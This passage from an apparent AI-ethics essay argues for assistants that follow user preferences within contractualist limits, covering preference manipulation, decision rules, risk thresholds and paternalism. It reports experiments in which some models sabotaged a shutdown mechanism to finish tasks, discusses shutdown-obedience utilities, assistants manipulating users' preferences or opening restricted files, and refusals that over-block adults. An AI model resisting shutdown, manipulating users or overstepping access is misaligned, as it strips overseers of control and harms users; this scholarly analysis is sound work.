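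Hard choices therefore give a second reason, besides representative and symbolic value, why preferences should still decide as prediction improves. This reason relies on the strong claim that people can make something matter more by committing to it. Someone who rejects that claim can still say that the patient should choose because she will live with the result. Chang's views support the two-tier design only in part. She thinks machines should work with values instead of preferences, since a narcissist's preferences may stay narcissistic however informed and logical he becomes. She also doubts that general principles can exclude more than the most extreme misbehaviour.

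There is a practical difficulty as well. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built to optimise several objectives at once cannot identify incommensurable options, and that putting a human in the loop is not enough in many settings. Chang accepts that her design would be too slow for some uses. But she also allows reasons from outside the comparison, such as being in a hurry, to justify a coin toss. So an assistant can just pick a tea. With a doctor or a career it should set out the differences, and leave the decision to the user. (How to write such gaps in a ranking into a decision rule is a separate problem.)

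### Preferences that circumstances or the AI have shaped

A basic assistance game treats $\theta$ as fixed, but people's preferences change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people learn, reflect, drift, adapt to what is available, and sometimes change themselves on purpose, for example by practising an art in order to appreciate it. Informed preferences can account for learning and perhaps reflection, but not for the other changes, because there the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. An assistant that serves only present preferences risks shifting them in ways the person would not welcome. One that averages over a person's past, present and future selves needs weights for them, and has to treat one person as several.

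When people's preferences have adapted to bad circumstances, each of the two tiers handles part of the problem. Suppose doctors have dismissed a patient's concerns for years, and she now asks for the shortest appointment because she expects nothing from a longer one. Her low expectations don't weaken her claims on the clinic, since those rest on generic reasons. She could still reject a principle that gave less time to people who had learned to expect less. But she decides how long a visit to ask for. The assistant should tell her that a longer one is available and how it might help, then book the short one if she still wants it. Overruling her would treat her as incompetent because other people had treated her badly.

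The AI's own influence is harder to deal with. Kanwal and Tran put it into a single expression:

$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

Here $x$ is the state of the world, $\theta$ the person's preferences, $b$ her beliefs, $a$ the AI's action and $m$ the way the system presents things to her. Because $\theta$ appears on both sides, what the AI does now affects what she wants later. A system that maximises satisfaction can then succeed by making her easier to satisfy. Kanwal and Tran give the example of a recommender that serves shorter and shorter videos because people enjoy them immediately, which may leave users less able to enjoy anything long.

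A user's choices have authority because they express what she cares about when she chooses under decent conditions. A system that exploits her weaknesses to shape her preferences undermines those conditions, so the reason for following her preferences is also a reason not to manufacture them. The limits should therefore include a ban on manipulation, even though the person it protects is the user herself.

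The limits can't ban all influence. Kanwal and Tran discuss a criterion from earlier work by Carroll and colleagues, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences under consideration. Inaction always passes this test, and in practice little else may pass. An assistant that passed by never booking anything would avoid manipulating people but wouldn't help them.

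Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints instead. The system should avoid stirring up conflict between the layers of a person's preferences and should lead to outcomes she will endorse at the end. It should limit how far and how fast it changes her preferences, compared with a baseline. It should not worsen the factual errors behind those preferences. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

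The second constraint would be dangerous alone, because the system may have shaped the preferences she has at the end, and a thorough enough manipulation would win her endorsement. The cap on change is meant to prevent that, but it also limits changes caused by honest information. A patient who learns that her rash may be serious might change all her plans in a minute. Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with the setting, so that one might compare teaching software with a human tutor. If the baseline were an honest doctor, the assistant would be free to tell her. But then the moral judgment lies in the choice of baseline. They admit that a baseline of leaving people alone fails where discrimination, addiction or violence has shaped what people want.

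A two-tier assistant could consider how it influences the user before considering how much. It may give her true and relevant information, suggest an option she hasn't thought of, remind her what she said last month, and ask her questions. It must not hide options, wait for a weak moment, or repeat a suggestion until she gives in. This test permits large changes of mind if the means are acceptable, and excludes some small ones because the means are not. It is less good at catching slow drift, in which no single step looks wrong, so a running measure of influence like Kanwal and Tran's would be a useful warning in those cases.

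### Personalised and average preferences

If each user's preferences decide within the limits, a model should not give everyone what the average user likes. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, June 2026) makes this case against the usual way of training chatbots, which merges many raters' judgements into one score. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the model learns to be direct with everybody. The problem gets worse with each added trait. If 60% of people share the majority taste on each of directness, formality and length, and the three are independent, only about 22% share it on all three.

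Gârbacea cites results on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text, in which personalised models did 15–30% better than non-personalised ones. Training a separate model for each user would cost too much, but a developer can add a small set of adjustable parameters for each user or give the model notes about that user.

This is not a case for letting users have whatever they like. Gârbacea sorts a model's behaviour into three groups:

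| Treatment | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Personalise freely | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Personalise with safeguards | Value-laden or sensitive topics, emotionally charged situations, vulnerable users |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, misinformation, content that harms third parties |

The scheme is close to a two-tier design, though it is based on a distinction between behaviour that affects other people and behaviour that mainly affects the user. That distinction doesn't explain why accuracy belongs in the last row, since a writer who wants to hear that her dull novel is brilliant harms nobody else. The value of choice explains it better, because people can't make good choices based on falsehoods, and anyone who relies on an assistant needs to know that it doesn't adjust the facts to suit them.

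Gârbacea worries that a model which satisfies present preferences too well may lock them in, by removing the friction that makes people reconsider. She proposes exposing users to a range of views, which she thinks many of them would want anyway. Forcing this on users who don't want it would override their preference about what they read. An assistant that never hides the existence of other views but lets users skip them is easier to justify. Designing for average preferences does not avoid this problem. Gârbacea cites a study in which heavy use of language models raised the number of essays that stayed neutral on a contested question by nearly 70%.

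### When "just a preference" hides something

Critics can object that calling something a preference is a way to avoid moral questions about it. Even preferences about tone involve values. Gârbacea points out that preferring answers that admit uncertainty may express a belief in humility, while preferring confident ones may express a different attitude to authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more serious example, in which someone goes to the cinema when a charity could have used the time and ticket money to save a life.

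The objection is mistaken because a choice can matter a great deal without the chooser owing other people a justification for it. Choosing a religion or a career and having a child are examples, and they fall within the latitude partly because they matter so much to the person who will live with them. "Just" is the wrong word for these choices, but they are still hers to make. Buying a cinema ticket instead of giving to charity is different, because the people the charity would have helped may have a real complaint. But their complaint is against her, and it doesn't entitle her assistant to withhold the ticket.

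The critics are right when calling a request a preference hides its effect on someone else. Suppose one patient asks for a woman to carry out an intimate examination, and another asks not to see any doctor with a foreign name. A search filter would treat both as preferences about doctors. But if assistants everywhere applied the second filter, some doctors would lose work because of their ancestry. Those doctors could reject a principle that allowed this, because it disrespects them as well as reducing their income. The second preference is therefore outside the justifiable limits, and a designer who sorted requests only by topic would miss this.

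It is less clear what the assistant should do about choices that cause harm only when many people make them. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight when a train would do. If an established practice ruled out such flights, the assistant should respect it, as it respects a clinic's queue. Where people need a norm but don't yet have one, Scanlon now thinks their obligation is to make some effort to establish it, so the assistant should book the flight. It may also show her the train, which she can easily ignore.

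## Combining limits and preferences in one decision rule

To build a two-tier assistant, a designer has to say exactly how the limits and the user's preferences produce a choice. The assistant first removes every action that the principles exclude, then takes whichever remaining action the user likes best. Let $A$ be the set of available actions, $P$ the set of principles, and $u(a)$ the value the user puts on action $a$. The permissible set, which is the latitude in formal terms, is

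$$A_P = \{a \in A : \text{no principle in } P \text{ excludes } a\}$$

and the assistant chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A_P} u(a)$$

which is the permissible action with the highest value for the user.

Suppose the patient who wants an appointment values holding slots under false names at 95, joining the cancellation list at 75 and taking the first free slot at 60. The assistant rules out false names at the first step, then puts her on the cancellation list, the remaining option she values most. The order of the steps matters because an assistant that picked her favourite first and then checked it against the principles would pick false names, reject them, and have no option left.

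### Exclusion and penalties

A designer could instead keep every action in the running and mark down the wrong ones. This suits machine learning, which usually trains a system to raise a single score. Let $w(a)$ be 1 if an action breaks a principle and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\lambda$ be the size of the penalty. The assistant then looks for the highest value of

$$u(a) - \lambda\, w(a)$$

With a penalty of 30, the score for false names falls to 65 and the list wins with 75, so the two rules agree. They disagree if all the patient's values double but the penalty stays at 30.

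| Patient's values | Cancellation list | False names after the penalty | Penalty rule picks | Two-tier rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75 | 95 − 30 = 65 | The list | The list |
| Doubled | 150 | 190 − 30 = 160 | False names | The list |

The doubled numbers could mean that she cares twice as much about everything. If so, the penalty rule lets the strength of her feelings outweigh the other patients' interests, which generic reasons were supposed to prevent. But the doubling could also be only a change of unit. In expected utility theory, a person's numbers represent only how she ranks options and gambles between them, so 150 and 190 can describe the same preferences as 75 and 95. The size of a penalty of 30 is therefore undefined until someone fixes the unit.

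The designer could fix it by scoring every user's options from 0 for her worst to 100 for her best. That rules out doubling, but a strong enough preference can still outweigh the penalty. A patient who hates uncertainty might score the list at 60 and false names at 95, and her gain of 35 would exceed a penalty of 30. If the designer sets the penalty equal to the other patients' losses, the rule becomes preference aggregation.

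Penalties do have the advantage of responding to high stakes. In a two-tier design, the designers have to write exceptions for emergencies into the principles, as with the patient's fever. This takes more work, but it keeps the exceptions from depending on the score the patient gives her need.

### Infinite penalties and ranked values

A penalty larger than any possible gain would make the two rules agree, as long as at least one action is permissible. On a scale from 0 to 100, a penalty of 101 is enough for a single booking. But one wrong act can produce gains at many bookings. If an assistant invents a patient once and gains 20 points from her record at every booking, the total gain exceeds even a penalty of 1,000 by the 51st booking.

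*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes the same problem in an assistance game where the human can tell the robot to shut down. The robot should obey, should neither block a shutdown nor cause one against the human's wishes, and should otherwise do its job well. A bonus for obeying works only if it exceeds the most the robot could gain on its task by disobeying. If the robot has $k$ tasks, the gains add up, so the bonus has to grow with $k$, which has no upper limit. An infinite bonus makes the robot useless. Infinity plus 75 is no more than infinity plus 60, so every obedient action has the same value and the robot has no basis for choosing a good one over a bad one.

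An infinite penalty does slightly better because permissible actions keep their ordinary scores, but it fails once there is any risk of wrongdoing. Even a tiny chance multiplied by an infinite penalty gives an infinite expected loss, so an action with a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking a principle scores no better than one that certainly breaks it.

Benavoli and colleagues solve their problem with a *lexicographic* utility, which gives each action several values and compares them in dictionary order, so the second value matters only when the first values tie. If the first value is 1 for a permissible action and 0 for a forbidden one, the cancellation list scores (1, 75), the free slot (1, 60) and false names (0, 95). Doubling the second value for false names gives (0, 190), which still ranks below the other two. Whenever at least one action is permissible, this gives the same answer as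 the two-tier rule.

Preferences of this kind are *non-Archimedean*. A scale is Archimedean if enough small amounts always add up to more than any large one. These preferences don't fit such a scale, because no number of second-priority points outweighs one first-priority point. Ordinary expected utility theory assumes an Archimedean scale, so it cannot represent absolute priorities.

This argument comes from researchers who work within Russell's framework, though they say they don't fully endorse its utilitarianism. They also recommend building the top layer into the robot and having it learn only the lower one from people's choices. If the training data don't record when the human wanted a shutdown, the robot learns whichever choice was more common and may make it every time. A two-tier assistant likewise needs to have its limits built in and to learn its user's tastes.

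Declaring a priority doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, is supposed to take precedence over the user's message. Yet most of the models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

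Work on personalised chatbots often describes the same hierarchy in words. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, put three universal values (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) first, and have the model optimise personal preferences within the ethical boundaries that these values define. Their formula for judging a response covers only the second part. A user has a stance $p_i$ between −1 and 1 on each trait, a response has a rating $r_i$ on the same trait, and her overall judgement is the sum of the products:

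$$R = p_1r_1 + p_2r_2 + \dots + p_Dr_D$$

Suppose a novelist's stance is 1 on flattery and 0.2 on accuracy. A flattering but false review, rated 1 and −1, scores 0.8. An honest one, rated 0 and 1, scores 0.2. The sum alone would select the false review, so the system has to remove it before scoring. Guan and colleagues also describe giving the universal values weights, which sounds more like a penalty than a limit. Including helpfulness among the limits is odd, since what helps a user depends largely on what she wants.

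### Uncertainty about whether an action is forbidden

The rule so far assumes certainty about which actions are permissible. Suppose the patient asks the assistant to hold a second slot for her mother. The booking is honest unless the patient has made her mother up, in which case it uses a false name. The assistant estimates a 4% chance of that.

As D'Alessandro objected, an AI that could never risk breaking a rule could never act. In an example from Benavoli and colleagues, a robot with an absolute rule against killing won't even drive to fetch a coffee. An assistant that respected a limit only when certain of breaking it would hardly ever respect it, because it is hardly ever certain. The obvious compromise is a threshold $t$:

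$$A_t = \{a \in A : \Pr(a \text{ breaks a principle}) \le t\}$$

A fixed risk threshold creates a sharp jump in what the assistant may do. With a 5% threshold, it may take a 4.9% risk for a trivial convenience but not a 5.1% risk for someone who badly needs the slot.

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a further difficulty. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Nobody is sure whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose it is permissible to shoot if the chance that he is innocent is low enough. With two such skiers on two slopes, each chance may be just below the threshold while the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above it. It then seems permissible to shoot each skier but not to shoot both. Likewise, if two independent bookings each have a 4% chance of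 being false, the chance that at least one is false is 7.8%, and for twenty such bookings it is about 56%.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that we owe constraints to individual people, not to sums of people. Each skier has a claim not to be shot if innocent, and nobody has a separate claim about the pair. This reply fits contractualism well, but it doesn't allow the assistant at the clinic to treat each booking separately, because every booking puts the same waiting patients at risk. A patient who finds the calendar full can object to the total risk that the bookings impose on her.

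The result of applying a threshold also depends on how the possibilities are described. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, makes this objection to theories that ignore improbable states of the world. Suppose there is a 6% chance that the mother's booking is false, made up of a 2% chance each that she never existed, that she has died, and that she lives abroad and won't come. An assistant that ignored each possibility below 5% would ignore all three. It can avoid this by adding up the chances of every way an action could break a principle before comparing the total with the threshold.

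Searching for the best option makes errors in the assistant's check worse. Suppose an assistant thinks of 100 forbidden ways to get an early slot, and its check has an independent 5% chance of missing each one. The chance that it misses at least one is over 99%. Those it misses may well suit the user better than any honest option, so the assistant will tend to pick them. A penalty rule has the same weakness, because the assistant can't penalise an action it doesn't recognise as wrong. A designer can reduce the danger by limiting how many schemes the assistant considers, or by checking the winning option again more carefully.

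It also helps to write principles about conduct the assistant can verify. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is a manageable limit because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its effects, for instance by having a pilot ready when the autopilot switches off. A clinic might similarly allow an assistant to hold a slot for a relative once it has given the relative's date of birth and a way to reach her. The assistant then knows whether it has complied, even if it can't be sure the relative exists. Someone still has to decide how much checking is enough, but they can do so by comparing the burdens on everyone concerned, without picking one percentage for every kind of wrong.

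Preferentists also face the problem of small probabilities, the danger that tiny chances of enormous stakes will dominate moral decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats this as a difficulty for both consequentialists and their opponents.

### When every action breaks a principle

A booking assistant can nearly always refuse, so its permissible set is rarely empty. A car already moving at speed doesn't have that option, and neither does an assistant that runs the clinic's calendar. If a fault has left two patients with confirmations for the same nine o'clock slot, a principle that requires the clinic to honour confirmed bookings rules out turning either away.

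The contractualist test itself should not produce an empty set. In its simplest version, a person can reasonably reject a principle only if the heaviest burden it places on anyone is heavier than the heaviest burden under some alternative. In any finite set of principles that people could follow, at least one has a heaviest burden no heavier than that of any other, so nobody can reasonably reject it. An empty set therefore usually means that the assistant is using rules written for ordinary cases, and it should go back to comparing burdens. If one patient has chest pains and the other has come for a routine check-up, the assistant should move the check-up and apologise.

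The guarantee is weaker under limited aggregation. Many small burdens may outweigh a moderate one, and many moderate burdens may outweigh a severe one, but no number of small burdens can outweigh a severe one. Comparisons can then form a cycle in which every principle faces an objection from someone.

A lexicographic rule that grades actions only as permissible or impermissible handles the double booking badly. Both actions score 0 on the first value, so the clinic's preferences decide, and the clinic might prefer the patient who pays more. When no action is permissible, the assistant could instead use the heaviest burden on any one person as the first value. It should not do this in other cases, because preferences would then decide only between actions with exactly equal burdens, and the clinic would have almost no latitude.

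### When the user has no single favourite

The formula for $a^*$ also assumes that the user can rank her options. A patient who can't rank a quick visit to a stranger against a long wait for a doctor she trusts has no highest value for the assistant to find. The second step then has to keep every option that nothing else beats:

$$M = \{a \in A_P : \text{no } b \in A_P \text{ is better than } a \text{ for the user}\}$$

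Suppose a patient rates appointments separately for speed and trust. She gives (9, 3) to a Monday appointment with a doctor she doesn't know, (8, 3) to a Tuesday appointment with the same doctor, and (2, 9) to an appointment with her own doctor in two weeks. The Tuesday appointment is ruled out because Monday's is faster and rated no lower for trust. The other two remain options.

A designer could force a result by averaging the two ratings, but small changes in the weights can reverse it. If speed counts for half, Monday wins by 6 to 5.5. If it counts for 40%, her own doctor wins by 6.2 to 5.4. Benavoli and colleagues assume that people forced to choose between such options use slightly different weights each time. They prove that a perfectly rational person will then look erratic to the robot, and that a robot certain of her values will stop deferring to her. They therefore criticise the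 usual way of collecting training data for chatbots, in which raters must pick one of two answers. Letting raters say that they can't compare the answers would remove this source of apparent irrationality.

People often make such choices in two stages, first discarding the clearly worse options and then using some secondary consideration to choose among the rest. An assistant can do the first stage and leave the second to the patient. It should not favor a clinic because that clinic pays the assistant's developer a commission, since the patient's lack of a preference among the remaining options does not justify substituting someone else's.

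### Approximating the limits at low cost

An assistant can't list every standpoint and compare every burden each time it books a slot. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, by Levine and colleagues, proposes that AI systems use shortcuts to approximate what people would agree to, and spend more effort only when the added accuracy is worth it. The shortcuts differ in what the bargain is about and in whether the bargaining is real, simulated or already done.

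| Source of the agreement | This particular case | How much each person's welfare counts | A general rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bargaining | The people affected negotiate | A public health body sets weights for sharing out resources | A legislature negotiates a law |
| Simulated bargaining | *Virtual bargaining*: model what these people would agree to | *Implied valuation*: work out how much an action suggests the agent values someone | *Universalization*: imagine everyone acting on the rule |
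| Stored results | Follow a precedent | Apply stored weights | Apply a stored rule |

Applying a stored rule takes the least effort, and actually negotiating a particular case takes the most. At the clinic, "no false names" could be a stored rule, and working out what would happen if every assistant held four slots is an example of universalization.

Levine and colleagues give one possible mathematical version of the ideal. It comes from the economist John Nash and picks the arrangement $x$ that maximises the product of everyone's gains over having no agreement, written $\Delta u_i(x)$ for person $i$. If one booking system gives two patients gains of 6 and 1, and another gives each of them 3, the second wins by 9 to 6, although the first has the higher total. The AI then chooses the shortcut $m$ that maximises

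$$\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right]$$

where $x_m$ is the arrangement that the shortcut leads to and $C$ is the cost of using it, including computing time and the trouble of asking people.

The Nash product avoids part of the problem with penalties, because doubling one patient's gains doubles the score of every arrangement and leaves their order unchanged. Subtracting the resources used in deliberation brings back a milder form of the problem. Doubled gains make resource-intensive deliberation look more worthwhile, so the AI may think harder about the cases of people who report stronger feelings. The formula also belongs to the bargaining tradition and protects only the people someone has included among the $N$. Levine and colleagues say that much of their account would still hold under a different ideal, and mention Scanlon's as one candidate. A two-tier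 design could therefore use the shortcuts without the Nash product.

The March 2026 version of the paper reports an experiment with DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The researchers developed their prompts on 130 stories in which a rich stranger offers a man money to do something to his neighbour's property while the neighbour is away and can't be reached. In a hard case, he would get $1 million for replacing one flower in the neighbour's flowerbed with a plastic one. In an easy case, he would get ten cents for pouring concrete down the drains. The main test used 240 stories about AI agents, half of them hard and half easy. In one hard case, an AI research assistant needs one figure from a colleague's restricted file to win a $1 million grant. The colleague can't be reached, and a mistake in the folder's settings has left the file open. In the easy version, the folder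 holds confidential genetic data and the figure would save about 15 minutes.

Each model answered under four kinds of prompt, which instructed it to answer only yes or no, to apply simple moral rules, to simulate a negotiation that would maximise mutual benefit, or to choose between rules and negotiation. Under the last prompt, it was to use rules for ordinary or low-stakes cases and negotiation for unusual ones with more at stake. Models did almost perfectly on the easy cases under all four prompts. On the hard cases, they did badly with rules and stayed close to perfect with negotiation, which used the most tokens (the pieces of text that models generate). Models that chose their own method were accurate and used a moderate number of tokens. The choice seemed to help most with o4-mini, the smallest model.

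These results show that a prompt can change how much effort a model spends and what it concludes. They are weaker evidence of whether the conclusions are right. The researchers set the correct answers by asking what would benefit everyone involved, so the negotiation prompt in effect gave models the criterion for grading their answers. In every hard case the correct answer was to break the rule, so a model that stuck to the rules was almost certain to get it wrong.

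Contractualists of Scanlon's kind should also worry about the instructions for the simulated negotiation, which told models to assume that their answer need not set a precedent. This assumption is strange for software that may face the same choice in thousands of offices. Dr. Chen might well welcome a grant for his colleague's group and still reasonably reject a principle that lets assistants open restricted files whenever they judge that the owner would agree, because nobody could then rely on a restricted folder. Universalization might have revealed this problem, but the experiment tested only stored rules and virtual bargaining.

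Levine and colleagues give a better example of an exception. A town bans noise after 10 p.m., but the reason for the rule no longer applies if every affected neighbour has agreed to a loud party on New Year's Eve. The neighbours have actually consented, whereas the assistant only imagines that Dr. Chen would consent.

The paper also supports something close to a two-tier design, which it calls "reasonable steerability". A personal AI should follow its user's preferences or values, but should not severely or permanently harm others or prevent other people's AI agents from achieving their goals. Read literally, the final condition would stop an assistant from booking a doctor's last free appointment, since another patient's assistant may be trying to book it too. The condition needs a principle that distinguishes fair from unfair ways for agents to compete.

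Gabriel and Franklin's June 2026 comment on the framework is relevant to what the shortcuts should approximate. It discusses the original theory, which is about human moral thinking, and suggests a modified version centred on impartial deliberation. They think this version could identify principles for AI alignment and help AI systems reason about morality efficiently. The change would matter most for people with little to offer in a bargain, such as the patients who need longer appointments. Protecting them need not make the assistant slower, because a stored rule takes just as long to apply whether it came from a bargain or from impartial deliberation. *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026) replies to 27 comments on the theory, including Gabriel and Franklin's, and uses them to revise it.

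A two-tier assistant is probably safest if it uses the toolbox differently for forbidding actions than for permitting them. If a simulated agreement suggests that an action the stored rules allow would seriously wrong someone, the assistant can hold back, and the user usually loses little by waiting. If it suggests that the assistant may break a stored rule, a mistake would harm someone who was never asked, so the assistant should try to ask that person first.

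## Where the limits fall in particular cases

Proposals to limit what an AI may do for its user often start from something like Mill's harm principle, which would let people use AI as they wish as long as they don't harm others. In a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel and Keeling quote a version from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive: "broad bounds set by society that are hard to break, and then user choice". They explain harm as an injury to particular people, or a setback to important interests that those people have rights to.

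The harm principle has to count only setbacks to interests that people have rights in. An assistant that books the last available appointment sets back the next patient, and if every setback counted as harm, it could do very little for anyone. But a designer then has to know which interests people have rights in before she can apply the principle, and contractualists compare burdens to find that out. So the harm principle is a fair summary of where many limits fall, but it doesn't do much to explain why they fall there.

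It also covers only what users do to other people. Gabriel and Keeling list six ways in which an assistant can wrongly favour one party over another. At the clinic they might look like this:

| Wrongly favours | At the expense of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | The user | Steers her to whichever doctor is easiest to book, so that it completes more tasks |
| The AI | Society | Spreads a false rumour about one clinic so that users accept slots at another |
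| The user | Society | Holds slots under false names |
| The developer | The user | Sends her to a clinic that pays the developer a commission |
| The developer | Society | Floods the clinic with automated calls because a better method would cost more |
| Society | The user | Talks her out of a visit she needs, to relieve a busy health service |

An assistant is supposed to favour its user to some extent. Gabriel and Keeling object only when it favours the user disproportionately. They think people should settle what is proportionate through principles with public support, rather than by weighing benefits against harms each time. They also don't treat every loss to the developer as a moral failure. Strong privacy protections might make an assistant unprofitable without making it ethically worse.

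### Burdens on other people

In the earlier example, an assistant checks a clinic's booking page every second. Suppose ten appointments a week come free through cancellations, and a hundred patients want one, half of whom have assistants. If everyone checks at about human speed, the patients without assistants might get five of the ten, but they get none if every assistant spots a free slot within a second.

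The user has good reason to want an early appointment without having to watch a screen all day. But she would lose little if her assistant checked every 15 minutes, or if the clinic offered cancelled slots from a waiting list. A patient who can only telephone can therefore reasonably reject unlimited checking, at least where appointments are scarce. The harm principle doesn't clearly support this conclusion, since nobody has a right to a cancelled slot before the clinic offers it.

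It is harder to say how much of an advantage is too much. People have always had unequal help, and a patient whose retired husband can phone all morning already does better than a patient who works in a factory. The limit probably falls where people without an assistant no longer have a real chance, but people will disagree about when that happens.

Bargaining is different. Suppose a user's assistant sells her old car for £500 more than she would have got herself. The buyer may mind this more than a few days' wait for a doctor. But he can always walk away, and sellers could hardly bargain at all if they had to reveal the lowest price they would take, so the assistant may keep hers secret. It must not say the brakes are sound when they aren't, because any buyer could reasonably reject a principle that put his life at risk for the sake of a sale. Whether it must mention a noisy gearbox is open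 to argument.

### Preferences about how others live

A husband and wife share a household assistant, and he tells it not to help her apply for jobs. The assistant should help her even if he feels strongly about this, because only personal objections count, and his is about her life.

He might add that if she takes a job, he will have to leave work early to collect the children. Any parent could understand that burden, but it doesn't give him a veto, because losing the chance to work is worse for her than rearranging his afternoons would be for him. It does give the couple something to discuss, and the assistant could help them draw up a rota.

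The same limits apply when the user's motives are kind. If a man wants his adult sister to stop smoking, an assistant can help him write to her. If it also has access to her shopping account, it should not cancel her cigarette orders, even though she might live longer if it did.

An assistant should still help with some external preferences. Suppose a user wants to campaign for a law that closes shops on Sundays. The campaign aims to change how other people live, and some shop workers would lose money if it succeeded, but most political campaigns have aims of this kind. Anyone, including the shop workers, could reasonably reject a principle that stopped people from getting help to argue for the laws they want. The assistant should help her make her case honestly, without inventing supporters. She can try to persuade her fellow citizens, but they can say no, which the wife in the shared household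 could not have done if the assistant had simply obeyed her husband.

Private groups fall in between. A religious club might ask its booking assistant to admit only members who follow its dress code. People who join such a club usually know its rules and can leave, and they have reason to want clubs of their own. The same rule would be harder to justify at a town's only swimming pool. Most of the disagreement is about groups that are very hard to leave, such as a close community someone grew up in.

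### Risks that fall on the user alone

Suppose three people each ask an assistant to plan a solo winter crossing of the same mountain range. One is an experienced climber of forty, another is a girl of fourteen, and the third is a man who has just written that he doesn't much care whether he comes back.

Under both the harm principle and contractualism, the assistant should help the climber. Rescue volunteers may object, but they can deal with that by setting terms for rescues. The climber has reason to want any warning that might change her mind, such as a bad avalanche forecast, but she also has reason not to want a lecture every time she asks about the route. Gabriel and Keeling hold that an assistant is aligned with its user when it benefits her at her request and in the way she expects. On that account, the assistant needs a special reason to protect her in ways she hasn't asked for.

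*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to improve users' well-being, responds to the charge of paternalism by proposing that users choose how much the model pushes back. They would also see a brief reason for each objection and be able to override it or switch to a less demanding mode. The climber could then ask the model to coach her strictly while she trains and just read the map on the mountain. The paper concedes that opting in does not remove all paternalism. Many people never change a default setting, so whoever sets the default in effect chooses for them.

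Mill meant his principle for adults, so it doesn't apply to the girl. She has reason to want both protection from dangers she can't yet judge and the chance to learn by doing things. Giving her the climber's route plan could lead to her death, while withholding it would delay her by a few years. The assistant should suggest a supervised course instead and encourage her to talk to her parents.

In practice, the assistant can't see who is typing. Suppose 1,000 people ask for the route and 20 are under sixteen. If the assistant refuses, each of the 980 adults has to spend an hour with a guidebook, which matters far less than a child's death. But the same comparison would favour refusing almost anything dangerous, even if only one child in a million asked for it, and adults would be left with an assistant fit for children. The ex post view has the same problem, and the remedy is to take account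 of how likely the harm is. Checking everyone's identity would distinguish adults from children better, but it would reduce the privacy of all 1,000. It seems reasonable to ask for stronger evidence of age as the danger rises, though people could still disagree a lot about particular cases.

The man who doesn't care whether he comes back is an adult, and under the harm principle he would be free to go. But his request has less authority than the climber's, because people usually choose badly in despair and often think differently later. Anyone who might one day be in his condition has reason to want an assistant that would neither help them act on it nor abandon them. The assistant should withhold the route, ask him directly whether he is thinking of killing himself, and help him reach a person who can support him.

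A bare refusal would be a poor substitute. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of refusals that draw on psychology, found that they scored better than ordinary refusals on several quality measures. But it warns that a badly judged refusal can still increase someone's distress, give them false reassurance or miss a crisis. Warmth also has risks because it can make a chatbot appear to have a therapist's authority.

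The override that suits the climber may be dangerous for this man, who could turn off the protection just when he needs it. One way round this would be to let people choose, while they are well, to delay certain changes by a day. Crises are also hard to recognise. Climbers joke about not coming back, and a user who receives a crisis message in reply to a joke may reasonably feel that the assistant has stopped listening.

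Refusals can also serve the developer while appearing to protect the user. A company that fears lawsuits has a motive to refuse the climber, and one that earns more from longer conversations has a motive to keep the despairing man talking to its chatbot instead of to a doctor. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that once users have come to rely on an assistant, its developer plausibly owes them the loyalty, care, good faith and candour that a trustee owes a beneficiary. A company that acted on either motive would breach that duty of loyalty.

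### Politically and morally contested answers

A user asks whether cities should shift police funding to social services. No answer would harm anyone in particular, so the harm principle is little help. But people on both sides have reason to object if a system that millions consult leans against them, and the user wants a useful answer.

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes a standard he calls *maximum equal approval*. When a question is controversial, the AI should give an answer that the same percentage of people on each side would say fairly includes their view, and that percentage should be as high as possible. Stray rejects the alternative of training the system never to change anyone's mind, because such a system would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might persuade somebody.

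Let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the two sides' approval of an answer $y$. One first discards any answer that could be replaced by another that one side likes better and the other likes at least as well. From the set $F$ of remaining answers, one picks

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in F} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

Suppose two sides score three answers (0.80, 0.40), (0.65, 0.63) and (0.50, 0.50). The third answer has equal scores, but it is eliminated because both sides prefer the second. The second is then chosen over the first because the gap between its scores is smaller.

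Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tried this with 7,434 Americans and 20 issues that depend mainly on values. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit, ranging from neutral to highly charged, and collected default answers from five models of early 2026. They also had GPT-5.4 write an answer for each side, and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each. Every participant stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's answers received these average ratings:

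| Type of answer | Approval on the more conservative side | Approval on the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
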